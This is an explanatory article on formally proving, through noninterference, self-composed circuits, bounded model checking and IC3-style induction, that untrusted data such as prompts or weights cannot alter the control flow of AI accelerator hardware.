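# Proving that untrusted data cannot alter control flow in AI accelerator hardware

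## What it means for data to leave a chip's control flow unaffected

Part of a digital chip's circuitry controls which operation runs next, in which clock cycle, and on which memory addresses. Hardware information-flow verification, a branch of formal verification, examines whether one piece of data in a chip design can influence some other part of the design. Applied to the control circuitry, it aims to prove that certain data, such as a customer's prompt or secret model weights, cannot alter what runs, when it runs, or where it reads and writes, whatever values the data take. Researchers have produced such proofs mostly for small processors and cryptographic circuits. AI chips are far larger and their makers seldom publish the designs, so much of what can be said about them is still inferred from the smaller cases.

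### Registers, datapath and control

Digital chips consist mainly of registers and logic gates. A register holds one or more bits. The gates between registers have no memory and compute new bits from the registers' current bits. A clock signal ticks at a steady rate, often around a billion times a second, and at every tick each register stores the value the gates have computed for it.

Designers write this down as rules of the form "after the next tick, this register holds a given function of the current registers and inputs". A description in that form is at the register-transfer level, or RTL. Software tools later translate it into gates and then into the layout that a factory needs. RTL is well suited to proofs because it is already mathematics. It defines a state, which is the contents of all the registers, and a function from the current state and inputs to the next state.

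Engineers divide a design into datapath and control. In a unit that multiplies matrices, the multipliers, the adders and the registers that accumulate sums belong to the datapath. Control is the rest: a counter for the current row, the address of the next operand, a few bits that record whether the unit is idle, loading or multiplying, and the signal that marks a result as ready. A wrong bit in the datapath gives a wrong number, while one in control can send a correct number to the wrong address or start an operation nobody requested.

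A small circuit can show how data affects control flow. It computes the dot product of four 8-bit weights and four 8-bit activations (the numbers that flow through a neural network), using one multiplier, one accumulator and a counter that selects the current element. One version always takes four cycles. Another skips zero weights, which add nothing to the sum, and spends one cycle on each non-zero weight. The skipping version raises its "done" signal after three cycles with weights 3, 0, 5, 2, and after four with 3, 1, 5, 2. The counter's value therefore depends on the weights, even though no wire copies a weight into it. *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification* (2023) gives the standard terms for this. An explicit flow is a direct assignment from one signal to another, while an implicit flow runs from a variable in a condition to whatever the design assigns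 under that condition. Data usually reach control through implicit flows, so their influence is easy to overlook when reading a design.

### The parts of an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for neural network arithmetic. It normally works for a host, an ordinary server processor that prepares the work and collects the results. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's first TPU, an early and simple accelerator. The host sends instructions over a standard server connection to an instruction buffer on the chip. A direct memory access (DMA) controller, a circuit that copies blocks of data without occupying a processor, moves data between host memory and a separate 24 MiB on-chip buffer. Data from this second buffer enter a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-and-add cells.

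The TPU's twelve-byte matrix instruction illustrates the division between datapath and control. Three bytes hold a buffer address, two an accumulator address and four a length; the rest hold the operation code and flags. None holds a weight or an activation. The datapath covers nearly two-thirds of the die and control 2 percent. Once the pipeline is running, multiplying B rows of 256 values takes B cycles whatever the values are, although the unit stalls if its data have not arrived. For reasons unrelated to security, Google's engineers wanted this regular timing, which makes response times predictable, and left out hardware support for sparse matrices, those with many zeros, to finish the chip sooner.

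Later chips have more control logic. AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI* describes Trainium, a training chip from Amazon's cloud division, as having four compute engines in each core. Each engine has its own sequencer, a circuit that fetches, decodes and issues instructions. The sequencers can branch, calculate addresses and trigger memory transfers. Every transfer needs a descriptor, a small record of the source address, destination address, block shape and stride between elements. According to AWS's *Descriptor Generation Engine (DGE) Reference*, the host can compute descriptors before the program starts, or the chip can generate them while the program runs, in some cases from index values stored in the same on-chip memory as the tensors. The direct memory access (DMA) engines that carry out the transfers take jobs from queues and update a semaphore, a shared counter,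 to signal completion, as described in AWS's *Introduction to Direct Memory Access (DMA) with NKI*. AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture Guide for NKI* lists eight cores and 128 DMA engines per Trainium2 chip.

An accelerator's control state is the set of registers and signals that determine what happens next. It is spread across instruction buffers, sequencer registers, descriptors, queue positions, semaphores and the counters inside the arithmetic arrays. A claim that data leave control unaffected has to cover all of these places that matter to the person relying on the claim.

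### Noninterference

The property itself is older than any of these chips. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, modelled a computer as a state machine on which several users issue commands. One function gives the next state after a command, and another gives the output that a particular user sees. A group of users G does not interfere with user u if, for every possible sequence of commands w,

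output to u after w = output to u after w with all of G's commands deleted.

If removing everything G did never changes what u sees, then u can learn nothing about G from the machine, and G cannot affect u through it.

In hardware it is more natural to change a value than to delete a command. Verification engineers pick a source, the data whose influence is under test, and a sink, the signals that the source must not influence. Noninterference then requires, in the wording of Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *SecIC3*, roughly this: any two executions that differ only in the source have the same values at the sink. Write p for all the inputs outside the source and c for the sink, and let both executions start from the same state apart from any source data already in it. The condition is

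for all executions A and B: if p_A(t) = p_B(t) in every cycle t, then c_A(t) = c_B(t) in every cycle t.

Because t counts clock cycles, the definition also covers timing. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) distinguishes functional leakage, where a result reveals a secret, from timing leakage, where the execution time reveals it. At RTL, a delay is a difference in signal values. For example, in cycle 3 the "done" signal is 1 in one execution and 0 in the other. The definition doesn't cover power draw or electromagnetic emissions, because RTL contains no signals for them. Goguen and Meseguer already excluded anything users learn by routes outside the model.

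The same condition can express confidentiality or integrity, depending on which signals a person labels as source and sink. For confidentiality, the source is a secret and the sink is something an outsider can observe. Suppose a company rents time on an accelerator and loads private weights. If the skipping dot-product circuit processes them, anyone who can time it learns how many weights are zero. For integrity, the source is data that an attacker supplies and the sink is something the attacker must not influence. In the same circuit, an attacker who supplies the weights can make the next operation start earlier, and in a worse design might change an address. Microarchitectural control-flow integrity (µCFI) is an integrity property of this kind for processors, and it limits how operand data may affect the program counter. If the labels are badly chosen, a proof can be valid without establishing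 the property that was needed.

The sink must also exclude the computed result, because a dot product has to depend on its weights. The claim therefore covers only the counter, the addresses and the "done" signal.

Ordinary hardware does not have this property by default. *SecIC3* includes a benchmark of ten open-source designs, none of them AI accelerators. They include multipliers, floating-point units, a cache and two RISC-V processor cores. For the arithmetic units, the source is the operands and the sink is the signal that marks a valid output. For the processors, the source is the register file and the sink is the signal that an instruction has completed. All ten designs fail when every input can take any value, but they pass once the engineers restrict the inputs, for instance to instructions that are supposed to take constant time.

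### Why the property needs two executions

Many useful properties of a circuit concern one execution at a time. For example, a recording of a single run can show a violation of "the write address never exceeds 4095." Noninterference concerns how runs with different data compare. If a recording shows the dot-product circuit finishing after three cycles, that may indicate a leak, or the circuit may always take three cycles. The recording can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show what would have happened with other weights.

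Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, turned this observation into a theory. They call one execution a trace and treat a system as the set of all its traces. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies the property if all its traces are in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, so it can specify how a system's traces must relate to each other. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and so is every other information-flow policy they examined.

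Refinement, which narrows the behaviors a specification allows, can also break a hyperproperty, though it cannot break an ordinary property. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit h, with the choice left open. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but an implementation that always outputs h meets the specification and leaks the secret. They show that refinement cannot break safety hyperproperties, those whose violations always appear in finitely many finite traces. For a deterministic circuit, the two-execution condition above is a safety hyperproperty, because two finite runs with the same public inputs and different sink values are enough to refute it.

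### Testing and model checking

A tester could run the dot-product circuit with two sets of weights and compare the timing. Four 8-bit weights make 32 bits, so there are 2^64 possible pairs of sets, about 1.8 × 10^19. Testing them all at a billion pairs per second would take about 585 years. Comparing every run with a single reference run cuts the work to 2^32 runs for one fixed set of activations. Letting the activations vary as well raises it to 2^64 runs, and that covers only one short operation that starts from reset, with no earlier operations.

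Random testing often works better than you would expect from these numbers, but it is bad at finding rare triggers. About one random set of weights in 64 contains a zero, so a few hundred trials would almost certainly expose the skipping circuit. If a design changed its timing for only one of the 2^32 weight sets, a million random trials would have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting it, but an attacker who knew the trigger would need only one attempt.

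A model checker is a program that takes a finite-state design and a property and either proves the property for all inputs and all cycles or returns a counterexample, an execution that breaks it. For noninterference, the counterexample is a pair of executions. The program uses a general argument rather than checking the pairs one by one. In the version of the circuit that always takes four cycles, the counter's next value depends only on its present value and the start signal. If two copies of the circuit have equal counters and receive the same start signal, their counters are equal after the next tick. The counters are equal at reset, so they are always equal. This argument covers all 2^64 pairs and operations of any length. Most of the work in a real proof is finding the equivalent argument for a design where it is less obvious.

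Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, notes that model checking is decidable for finite-state systems, so in principle it can always determine whether data affects a chip's control flow. He also notes that properties of the form "for all pairs of executions" are among the hyperproperties that take the least computation to check. But the computation grows with the number of states, and n bits of register can give 2^n states. The *SecIC3* benchmark's 64-bit multiplier, in its paired form, has 530 registers, and its pair of Rocket processor cores has 9,026. Google's first TPU has 28 MiB of on-chip memory, or roughly 235 million bits. A proof need not track most of those bits individually, but whoever writes it must justify leaving them out. Tan and colleagues write that formal security verification has so far been limited to small hardware systems and does not scale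 to real-world designs.

### Whose data an AI chip processes

Such a proof is worth attempting for AI chips because much of their data comes from untrusted sources. Prompts come from the public, training data often come from web pages that anyone can edit, and weights may come from a customer or from a download whose origin the operator cannot check. The chip that processes this data may hold another customer's secrets at the same time. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, list poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and timing measurements among the known attacks on such systems. They also find that security research has concentrated on graphics processors and paid little attention to TPUs or chips built for large language models.

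Noninterference helps with only some of these attacks. If a proof covers the whole control state, the operator can work out which operations run, when, and on which addresses without knowing the prompts or weights. The proof does not show that the arithmetic is correct. For example, a four-cycle circuit with a miswired adder satisfies noninterference even though it returns wrong sums. Correct arithmetic doesn't guarantee noninterference either, since the skipping dot-product circuit fails it despite always returning the correct sum.

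A model can still behave badly on a chip whose control flow is unaffected by data. Poisoned training data cause harm by changing the values of the weights, and a prompt that gets a language model to give dangerous advice works by changing the values of the activations. In both cases the chip can carry out exactly the schedule that the host requested. If host software then launches new work based on the model's answer, untrusted data have influenced what the system does, and no proof about the accelerator's RTL rules this out.

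## Stating the claim: sources, sinks, permitted flows and assumptions

A proof about a chip covers only the signals and conditions that somebody put into its claim. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SLED-IFV*, write a claim of this kind in four parts:

Q = (D, S, O, A)

D is the design in RTL, S is the source, and O is the sink (O stands for "observation"). A is the set of assumptions about everything else that reaches the design, such as which inputs the two executions share and which commands the host may send. The claim is noninterference from S to O for every pair of executions that satisfies A. In one case that Dai and colleagues verify, D is Ibex, a small open-source RISC-V processor. S is a word in its data memory, O is the sequence of memory requests it issues, and A fixes the program, which is designed to run in constant time.

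A model checker takes all four parts as given, so it gives no warning if an engineer forgets a sink or assumes too much.

### The example unit

The four-element dot-product circuit is small enough to write out in full. A trusted host sets "length", the number of elements to process (1 to 4), and raises "start". This sets "busy" to 1 and clears "done", the accumulator "acc" and the counter "index". At every tick while busy is 1, the fixed-time version applies three rules:

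- acc becomes acc + w[index] × a[index]
- index becomes index + 1, or 0 if it was length − 1
- if index was length − 1, busy becomes 0 and done becomes 1

The skipping version accumulates in the same way, but its index steps through only the non-zero weights, in order, and it finishes when none remain. With a length of 4, weights (3, 0, 5, 0) take 2 cycles and weights (3, 1, 5, 2) take 4.

| Cycle | Fixed-time, any weights | Skipping, (3, 0, 5, 0) | Skipping, (3, 1, 5, 2) |
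|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | index 0, done 0 | index 0, done 0 | index 0, done 0 |
| 2 | index 1, done 0 | index 2, done 0 | index 1, done 0 |
| 3 | index 2, done 0 | index 0, done 1 | index 2, done 0 |
| 4 | index 3, done 0 | index 0, done 1 | index 3, done 0 |
| 5 | index 0, done 1 | index 0, done 1 | index 0, done 1 |

The full claim for this unit is:

- D: the RTL of the unit, in one version or the other
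- S: all four weights and all four activations
- O: index, busy and done
- A: both executions start from reset, and the reset signal, start and length agree between them in every cycle

The fixed-time version satisfies the claim because the rules for index, busy and done do not use a weight, an activation or acc. The skipping version fails. The last two columns of the table give a counterexample, in which the executions already differ in cycle 2, when index is 2 in one and 1 in the other. If done were the only sink, the claim would still fail, but one cycle later.

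The length assumption requires only that the two executions use the same vector length, so one proof covers every length the host might choose. Fixing the length at 4 would leave shorter vectors unproved. The assumption still depends on the host, because if the supplier of the weights could also set the length, the two executions could use different lengths and the proof would no longer apply. A host that copies the length from a customer's request lets the customer decide how long the unit runs, even though the values in the request have no effect on that time.

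### Choosing the source and the design

Any input that an engineer leaves out of S ends up in A, because the two executions then receive the same value for it. If S contains the weights but not the activations, a circuit that skips zero activations would pass, since both executions would skip the same ones. An accelerator's inputs are worth checking one by one, because scale factors, lookup indices and whatever an earlier job left in the buffers can carry untrusted data, just as weights and activations can. Putting too much into S is a less serious mistake. If S includes the start signal, for example, the claim fails at once and the engineer sees why.

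Experienced engineers also misjudge which data matter. Deutschmann, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware*, examined SCARV, a RISC-V core hardened against timing attacks. They found that the address of a store instruction could affect its timing and, to their surprise, that the stored value could too. The core treats one range of addresses as device registers, including an interrupt timer, so a value stored there can determine when an interrupt arrives. A claim that listed only addresses as sources would have missed this.

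D must be specified with the same care, because RTL often has build options and operating modes. Deutschmann and colleagues verified Ibex in its "small" configuration with the slow multiplier, once with its data-independent timing mode off and once with it on. With the mode off, the time for multiplication, division and branches depends on their operands. Turning it on removes these dependencies, but a load or store whose address is not aligned to a memory word still causes two memory requests instead of one. Each result applies to this configuration in the mode that was verified.

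### Sinks in a chip without one program counter

In a processor, the program counter is a natural sink, but an accelerator may have several counterparts to it or none. VTA, an open-source accelerator described in *A Hardware-Software Blueprint for Flexible Deep Learning Specialization* (Moreau, Chen and colleagues, 2018), has four modules that fetch instructions, load data, compute and store results. The fetch module puts instructions on queues for the other three, which run in parallel. Other queues stop a module from reading a buffer before another has filled it. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) shows that one matrix instruction runs three nested loops. The instruction supplies the loop bounds, and short records called micro-ops supply the starting addresses in the on-chip buffers. The micro-ops contain no branches, so what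 VTA does next depends on the fetch address, the queues and the loop counters together.

Google's TPUv2 and TPUv3 are closer to processors. According to Norrie and Patil (2020), a scalar unit in each core fetches and decodes 322-bit instruction bundles for the scalar, vector and matrix units. The scalar unit also contains synchronisation flags and an interface to the DMA engines, and both influence what happens next as much as the fetch address does.

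The candidates for O in an accelerator are these:

| Candidate sink | What it determines | What a claim without it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-fetch address | Where the next instruction comes from | Data that redirect the chip to other code |
| Decoder outputs | Which operation runs, and on which unit | Data that the chip interprets as an operation |
| Sequencer and queue state | Which unit waits, and for what | A stall that occurs only for some values |
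| Loop counters | How often an operation repeats | Zero skipping |
| Transfer addresses and lengths | Which memory the chip reads and writes | A write outside the result buffer |
| Valid and ready signals | When two blocks exchange a value | Variable delay inside a block |
| Interrupts and error flags | When the host or another unit reacts | An exception that only some values cause |
| Completion time | When the host sees the result | Differences in total running time |

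Which rows a claim needs depends on who relies on it. A customer who fears that a neighbour could time the chip may need only the handshakes, interrupts and completion time. An operator who wants to know in advance which memory the chip will touch needs the addresses and counters. Completion time alone is a weak choice. For example, a third dot-product unit could visit only the non-zero weights and then idle until cycle 4. Its done signal would always rise at the same time, but its index would still depend on where the zeros are. If index serves as a memory address, anyone who can watch the memory bus can locate the zeros.

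An engineer may have to sort hundreds of internal registers into control and data, and Deutschmann and colleagues have a method that tolerates mistakes in this step. It first treats every register as control. Whenever the model checker finds that data can reach a register, the engineer decides whether the register legitimately holds data. In a circuit for the SHA-512 hash function, 5 of 37 registers remained as control. Wrongly labeling an internal control register as data cannot cause a false proof, because the method still compares the control outputs, but mislabeling a control output can, because the model checker then never compares that output.

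Engineers sometimes compare a sink only in certain cycles. In the Ibex claim, Dai and colleagues compare the memory address only when the processor issues a request. Memory that follows the protocol ignores the address at other times, so leftover values on those wires do not affect what it does, though they can still leak. In *FastPath*, Deutschmann, Meza and colleagues found that cv32e40s, a RISC-V processor intended for security applications, placed the operands of all instruction types on its data-memory interface even when the valid signal was low. Comparing the interface only during valid requests would have missed this. The restriction suits an integrity claim if the receiver obeys the valid signal, but a confidentiality claim should compare the wires in every cycle.

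### Selections that stay in the datapath

Neural networks often select values based on data. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes a positive number through and replaces a negative one with zero. Max pooling keeps the largest of several numbers. In RTL, both are conditions on data, and therefore implicit flows. Neither violates the claim, because the selected number goes into a data register that is not part of O. A typical ReLU uses a multiplexer (a switch that passes one of its inputs) to select the number or zero, which takes one cycle either way. No counter, address or valid signal depends on the selection.

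v. Gleissenthall, Stefan and colleagues (2019), in *IODINE*, found the same pattern in a floating-point unit whose RTL branches on the signs of its operands. They proved that the unit runs in constant time, because every branch delivers its result in the same cycle. The usual rules for constant-time software forbid branches on secret data, since a programmer cannot see what the processor's branch predictor will do with them. In RTL all of that state is visible, so a proof can allow the harmless branches.

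However, the result must be used only as data. If a ReLU feeds a unit that skips zeros, the sign of each number affects how long the next layer takes. Max pooling returns the largest value, but the related argmax operation returns its position, which a chip may use as an address. Models that route each token to a few "expert" subnetworks do something similar by design. A claim about the ReLU block alone would still hold in all these cases, so D has to include the circuits that use the block's output.

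### Assumptions that are too strong

The skipping unit satisfies its claim if A also requires every weight to be non-zero. The proof is then valid, but hardly any real workload meets that requirement. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues' VTA compiler, for example, pads matrices with zeros to match the hardware's block size. With 2 by 2 blocks, a 3 by 3 matrix becomes 4 by 4, and at least 7 of its 16 entries are zero. Under the even stronger assumption that both executions have the same weights and activations, any deterministic circuit would satisfy the claim. Contradictory assumptions exclude every execution, which makes every claim true. To catch such cases, Dai and colleagues deliberately insert a leak and check that the model checker finds it.

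An assumption about a signal deep inside the design is harder to judge. In *Solver-Aided Constant-Time Circuit Verification*, Kıcı, v. Gleissenthall and colleagues (2021) discuss a processor whose timing varies because its pipeline sometimes stalls. They assume that the program counter is the same in both of the executions being compared, which amounts to a rule that the program must not branch on secrets. Programmers can check that rule, but they would struggle to work out which programs keep the internal stall signal the same. Their tool, XENON, proposes assumptions of this kind for the engineer to accept or reject. They rejected one about a jump flag because the flag depends on register values, so the assumption would have restricted the data themselves.

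A good assumption is therefore one that some identifiable party can make true. The example multiplier in *IODINE* finishes early when an operand is zero, unless a configuration register forces it to take the slow path every time. "The register is set" is a reasonable assumption if trusted software sets it and nobody else can clear it. That nobody else can clear it is a separate claim, with untrusted users' inputs as the source and the configuration register as the sink. *Designing Secure Cryptographic Accelerators with Information Flow Enforcement* (Jiang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) includes a similar rule for an encryption accelerator, which lets any user read the configuration registers but only the supervisor change them.

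In practice, a proof can need many assumptions. For one RISC-V core, v. Gleissenthall and colleagues needed 69, and they warn that a wrong one could make a variable-time circuit pass as constant-time. Kıcı and colleagues needed 127 for SCARV, which has about 8,500 lines of code. Of the 127 assumptions, 73 require a register to start with the same value in both executions and 54 require a signal to stay equal throughout. Their AES-256 encryption circuit needed none. An accelerator with many modes and queues is likely to need many assumptions, as SCARV did.

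### Code that arrives as data

We have so far treated instructions and weights as separate inputs, but in many accelerators they share a memory or a transfer path. VTA reads its instructions, micro-ops, weights and activations from one region of DRAM, the large off-chip memory, and writes its results back there. According to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* (2020), TPUv2 has no instruction cache, and its DMA engines fill the instruction memory.

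The engineer has to separate trusted DMA traffic from untrusted data. Instructions, micro-ops and transfer descriptors are labelled trusted, and A requires them to be equal in the two executions. Weights, activations and results form the source, S. Without this split, the claim would either fail because S included instructions, which are supposed to control the chip, or cover no data because A required all DMA traffic to be equal. The engineer can assign the labels by address range or by the transfer that brought the words in.

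This split is sound only while the trusted words stay intact. In an example from Faure-Gignoux and colleagues, VTA multiplies two 16 by 16 matrices, and the results start 4,096 bytes before the micro-ops. A correct run writes 256 bytes of results. If a faulty store continued past 4,096 bytes, it would overwrite micro-ops with numbers computed from the weights, and VTA would later take buffer addresses from those numbers. The two-execution claim cannot detect this overwrite when the DRAM lies outside D, because it assumes that both executions fetch the same code.

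A separate proof has to show that nothing untrusted can overwrite the code. This proof concerns one execution at a time, and *Sockeye* (2025) contains a template for a similar case, the settings of an access-control unit. The engineer first shows that the settings are correct after setup, and then that any step starting with correct settings leaves them correct. For an accelerator, the property to prove would be that the code region still holds what the host loaded. This proof would be needed even if D included the DRAM, because a store that overwrote the code with the same wrong values in every execution would satisfy noninterference.

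The two proofs support each other. As long as the code is intact and data cannot affect addresses, the host can list every address the program will write, and check before the program starts that none lies in the code region. The argument is by induction over cycles, so it isn't circular. If the code is intact in one cycle, the program makes only the planned writes, which leave the code intact for the next cycle. The argument still needs an assumption about everything else that can write to the same DRAM, including the host and other devices.

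Hardware can also enforce the separation while it runs. In the accelerator of Jiang and colleagues, every cell of the key memory has a tag that records whose data it may hold, and the circuit checks the tag before each write. If a user who has two cells tries to write to a third that belongs to someone else, the circuit blocks the write. The design-time proof then must show that the RTL never omits the check.

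### Permitted flows

Some flows from source to sink are necessary, or minor enough to accept. A declassification states explicitly that such a flow is permitted. Specialists often reserve the word for confidentiality and call the integrity version endorsement, but both are exceptions to a ban on flows. µCFI, for instance, lets operands affect the program counter where the instruction set allows it. Encryption is the standard example for confidentiality. Ciphertext depends on the key, so a strict ban on flows from the key to the output would rule out any encryption circuit. Jiang and colleagues permit the flow only at the end of the last encryption round. They still forbid the release of intermediate results and any influence of the key on the valid signal, so a circuit whose timing depends on the key fails.

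Suppose an operator wants the speed of the skipping dot-product unit and is willing to reveal how many weights are non-zero. The claim then has one more condition:

if the two executions also have the same number of non-zero weights, then done agrees in every cycle.

The skipping unit satisfies this claim for a single operation of length 4. It no longer does if the sink includes index, because the weights (3, 0, 5, 2) and (3, 1, 0, 2) both take three cycles but visit different positions. To keep index in the sink, the operator would have to permit the whole pattern of zeros to flow to it. The pattern has 16 possible values, so permitting it can reveal up to 4 bits, compared with about 2.3 bits for the number of non-zero weights, which has 5 possible values. For integrity, permitting the number of non-zero weights means that whoever supplies the weights can choose among five finishing times.

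This extra condition is written the same way as an assumption but has a different meaning. An assumption excludes executions that the operator expects never to happen, while a declassification concerns executions that will happen and whose disclosures the operator accepts. If a claim lists "equal number of non-zero weights" among its assumptions without comment, a reader can't tell whether somebody enforces the condition or accepts the leak.

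Once a system permits exceptions, it no longer satisfies noninterference as a whole. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, point out that programmers can still concentrate their review on the statements that permit a flow. They also show how such a statement can go wrong in a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob, where the program accepts each bid as trustworthy and then announces the winner. The bids carry a label so strict that neither bidder can read them, but Bob can still set his bid to Alice's plus one without seeing hers and win at the lowest possible price. A less strict label on his bid prevents the attack, because secret data from Alice cannot then flow into it.

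So a permitted flow is safe only if the design also controls what data can enter it. Jiang and colleagues deal with a similar problem, in which an ordinary user asks the accelerator to encrypt with the supervisor's master key. The circuit blocks the release of the result because only a sufficiently trusted user may trigger that declassification. The dot-product unit would need a comparable rule, because if an attacker could get another customer's secret loaded into the weight buffer, the permitted count of non-zero weights would reveal something about that secret.

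## Proving it by running two copies of the circuit

Noninterference compares two executions, but an ordinary model checker proves properties of one execution at a time. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004) got around this for software in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* by joining a program to a copy of itself, so that one run of the joined program is a pair of runs of the original. Hardware engineers do the same with RTL and call the result a self-composition, or a miter.

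### Building the paired circuit

For a claim Q = (D, S, O, A), the construction has five steps:

1. Place two copies of the design D side by side. Every register now exists twice, for example as index₁ and index₂.
2. Connect each input that A requires to be equal to both copies. In the dot-product unit these are the reset signal, start and length.
3. Give each copy its own separate inputs for the source S, here the weights and activations, and leave them unconstrained.
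4. Add a comparator that outputs 1 whenever the sinks in O match, here index₁ = index₂, busy₁ = busy₂ and done₁ = done₂.
5. Ask a model checker to prove that the comparator outputs 1 in every cycle.

The last step checks an ordinary property of a single execution, because the two copies now form one circuit. The model checker covers every combination of source values in the two copies, so nobody has to describe an attack. Any other condition in the claim, including one that permits a flow, becomes a constraint on the two copies.

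### Looking for a leak with bounded checking

Write s for the contents of all registers in both copies, I(s) for "s is a reset state", T(s, s′) for "one clock tick can lead from s to s′", and P(s) for "the sinks match in s". Bounded model checking joins k ticks into one formula:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". A SAT solver then searches for bit values that make the formula true. A solution is a counterexample that gives the source data for each copy and the cycle in which the sinks diverge. If there is no solution, no leak exists within k ticks of reset. Earlier model checkers used decision diagrams, which could grow too large to store. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues showed in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* that SAT solvers could replace them.

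For the skipping unit, one such solution is the set of weights tabulated earlier, (3, 0, 5, 0) in one copy and (3, 1, 5, 2) in the other. The counters differ after cycle 1 and the finish signals differ after cycle 2. A real solver finds its own weights and might return a shorter counterexample, such as one where one copy's weights are all zero.

For the fixed-time unit the formula has no solution at any k, but each check covers only k ticks, and a host can keep starting new operations after that. In principle, a check settles the matter if k reaches the length of the shortest path between the two states that lie furthest apart, as *AutoCC* (Orenes-Vera, Yun and colleagues, 2023) explains. This is often impractical. Deutschmann and colleagues note that most practical designs need thousands of cycles to visit all their states, while a commercial tool may manage only a few cycles of a large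 design before it runs out of capacity. Bounded checking is therefore mainly a way of finding leaks. It will find any leak if it runs long enough, because every violation appears in some cycle K, as *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (2026) explains.

### Covering every cycle by induction

An inductive proof replaces the long chain of ticks with two short checks:

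I(s) ⇒ P(s)

P(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ P(s′)

The property holds at reset and no clock tick breaks it, so it always holds. *Sockeye* has a template that applies the same two checks to a pair of whole systems-on-chip, one after setup and the other for an arbitrary step.

Suppose P requires only that the finish signals agree, meaning busy₁ = busy₂ and done₁ = done₂. P is true of the fixed-time unit, but the second check fails because the solver may begin in any state that satisfies P, including one the unit can never reach. For example, it can choose a length of 4, with both copies busy, neither done, index₁ = 3 and index₂ = 1. At the next tick the first copy finishes and the second continues, which violates P. Bradley, in *Understanding IC3*, calls such a state a counterexample to induction. It shows that P is too weak to guarantee that it still holds in the next cycle, but it does not refute the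 property.

P is missing the condition that the counters agree, index₁ = index₂. When the engineer adds it, the second check succeeds, because the rules for index, busy and done use only values that match in the two copies. This completes the proof, which covers any number of operations in any order. The proof would have succeeded at the first attempt if the engineer had used the full claim, which includes index among the sinks.

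The added equality would not have been enough alone, because if busy₁ and busy₂ could differ, one counter would advance while the other did not. Neither equality is inductive without the other, which is common in such proofs. Bradley's example is a loop that starts with x and y equal to 1 and sets both to x + y at every step. Neither "x is at least 0" nor "y is at least 1" is inductive by itself, but the two together are.

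The strengthened property does not include the weights, the activations or the accumulators. The solver can therefore leave two 18-bit accumulators with arbitrary contents and avoid analyzing multiplication, normally one of the hardest operations for these tools. Deutschmann and colleagues found that multipliers caused no difficulty in real designs because only the differences between the copies mattered.

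Assuming the property for several cycles in a row sometimes avoids the need to look for extra facts. *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) describes induction methods of this kind, usually called k-induction. The second check assumes P in k consecutive states and tests whether it holds in the next. For the fixed-time unit, k = 4 works if the host keeps length constant during an operation, because two unequal counters cannot both run for that long without one finishing first and breaking the assumption. But the same unit built for 1,024 elements would need k = 1,024, whereas the one-line fact about the counters works for any size.

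### Letting the model checker find the missing fact

In a design with hundreds of registers, somebody or something has to discover facts like index₁ = index₂. IC3, also called property-directed reachability or PDR, does this automatically. It maintains a sequence of sets of states, called frames: F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ contains the reset states. Each Fᵢ contains every state the circuit can reach within i ticks, and usually some that it cannot reach. The frames satisfy

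F₀ = I, Fᵢ ⇒ Fᵢ₊₁, Fᵢ(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ Fᵢ₊₁(s′)

and every frame except possibly the newest lies inside P. The algorithm asks whether one tick from the newest safe frame can break P. If it can, the solver returns a state from which that happens, and IC3 tries to show that the state is unreachable within the number of ticks considered so far. It may first have to exclude that state's predecessors, and their predecessors in turn. If this chain leads back to a reset state, the property is false and the chain is a counterexample. Otherwise IC3 excludes the state from the frames, along with as many similar states as it can.

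With the fixed-time unit, the solver might return the state above, in which index₁ is 3 and index₂ is 1. IC3 can drop irrelevant details, such as the accumulator contents, and exclude every state in which the upper bit of index₁ is 1 and that of index₂ is 0. It then needs to exclude the reverse case and both cases for the lower bit. Together, the four exclusions are equivalent to index₁ = index₂. Once two neighbouring frames are identical, no tick can lead from a state inside the frame to one outside it, so the frame is an inductive invariant that proves P.

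According to Bradley, IC3 needs relatively little memory because it solves many small queries about single ticks instead of one long formula. He adds that bounded checking often finds bugs faster, though IC3 has found deep bugs in industry that other formal techniques missed. The example also shows a weakness in paired circuits. *SecIC3* notes that proving two n-bit registers equal takes at least 2n exclusions, so a single 32-bit address needs at least 64, and a large design may need many such equalities.

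### UPEC-DIT and data-oblivious hardware

A group at the university RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau has taken the inductive approach furthest on open-source designs. Its method, Unique Program Execution Checking (UPEC), first appeared in *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018), which used it to look for secrets leaking from the memory of a RISC-V processor. *VeriCHERI* (2024) later adapted it to processors with CHERI memory protection. These methods start both copies from a symbolic state, whose bits the solver may choose freely. As *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) explains, this state covers every possible history of inputs, so checking a few cycles can prove a property for all time. The disadvantage, as seen above, is that the solver may choose states the circuit never reaches.

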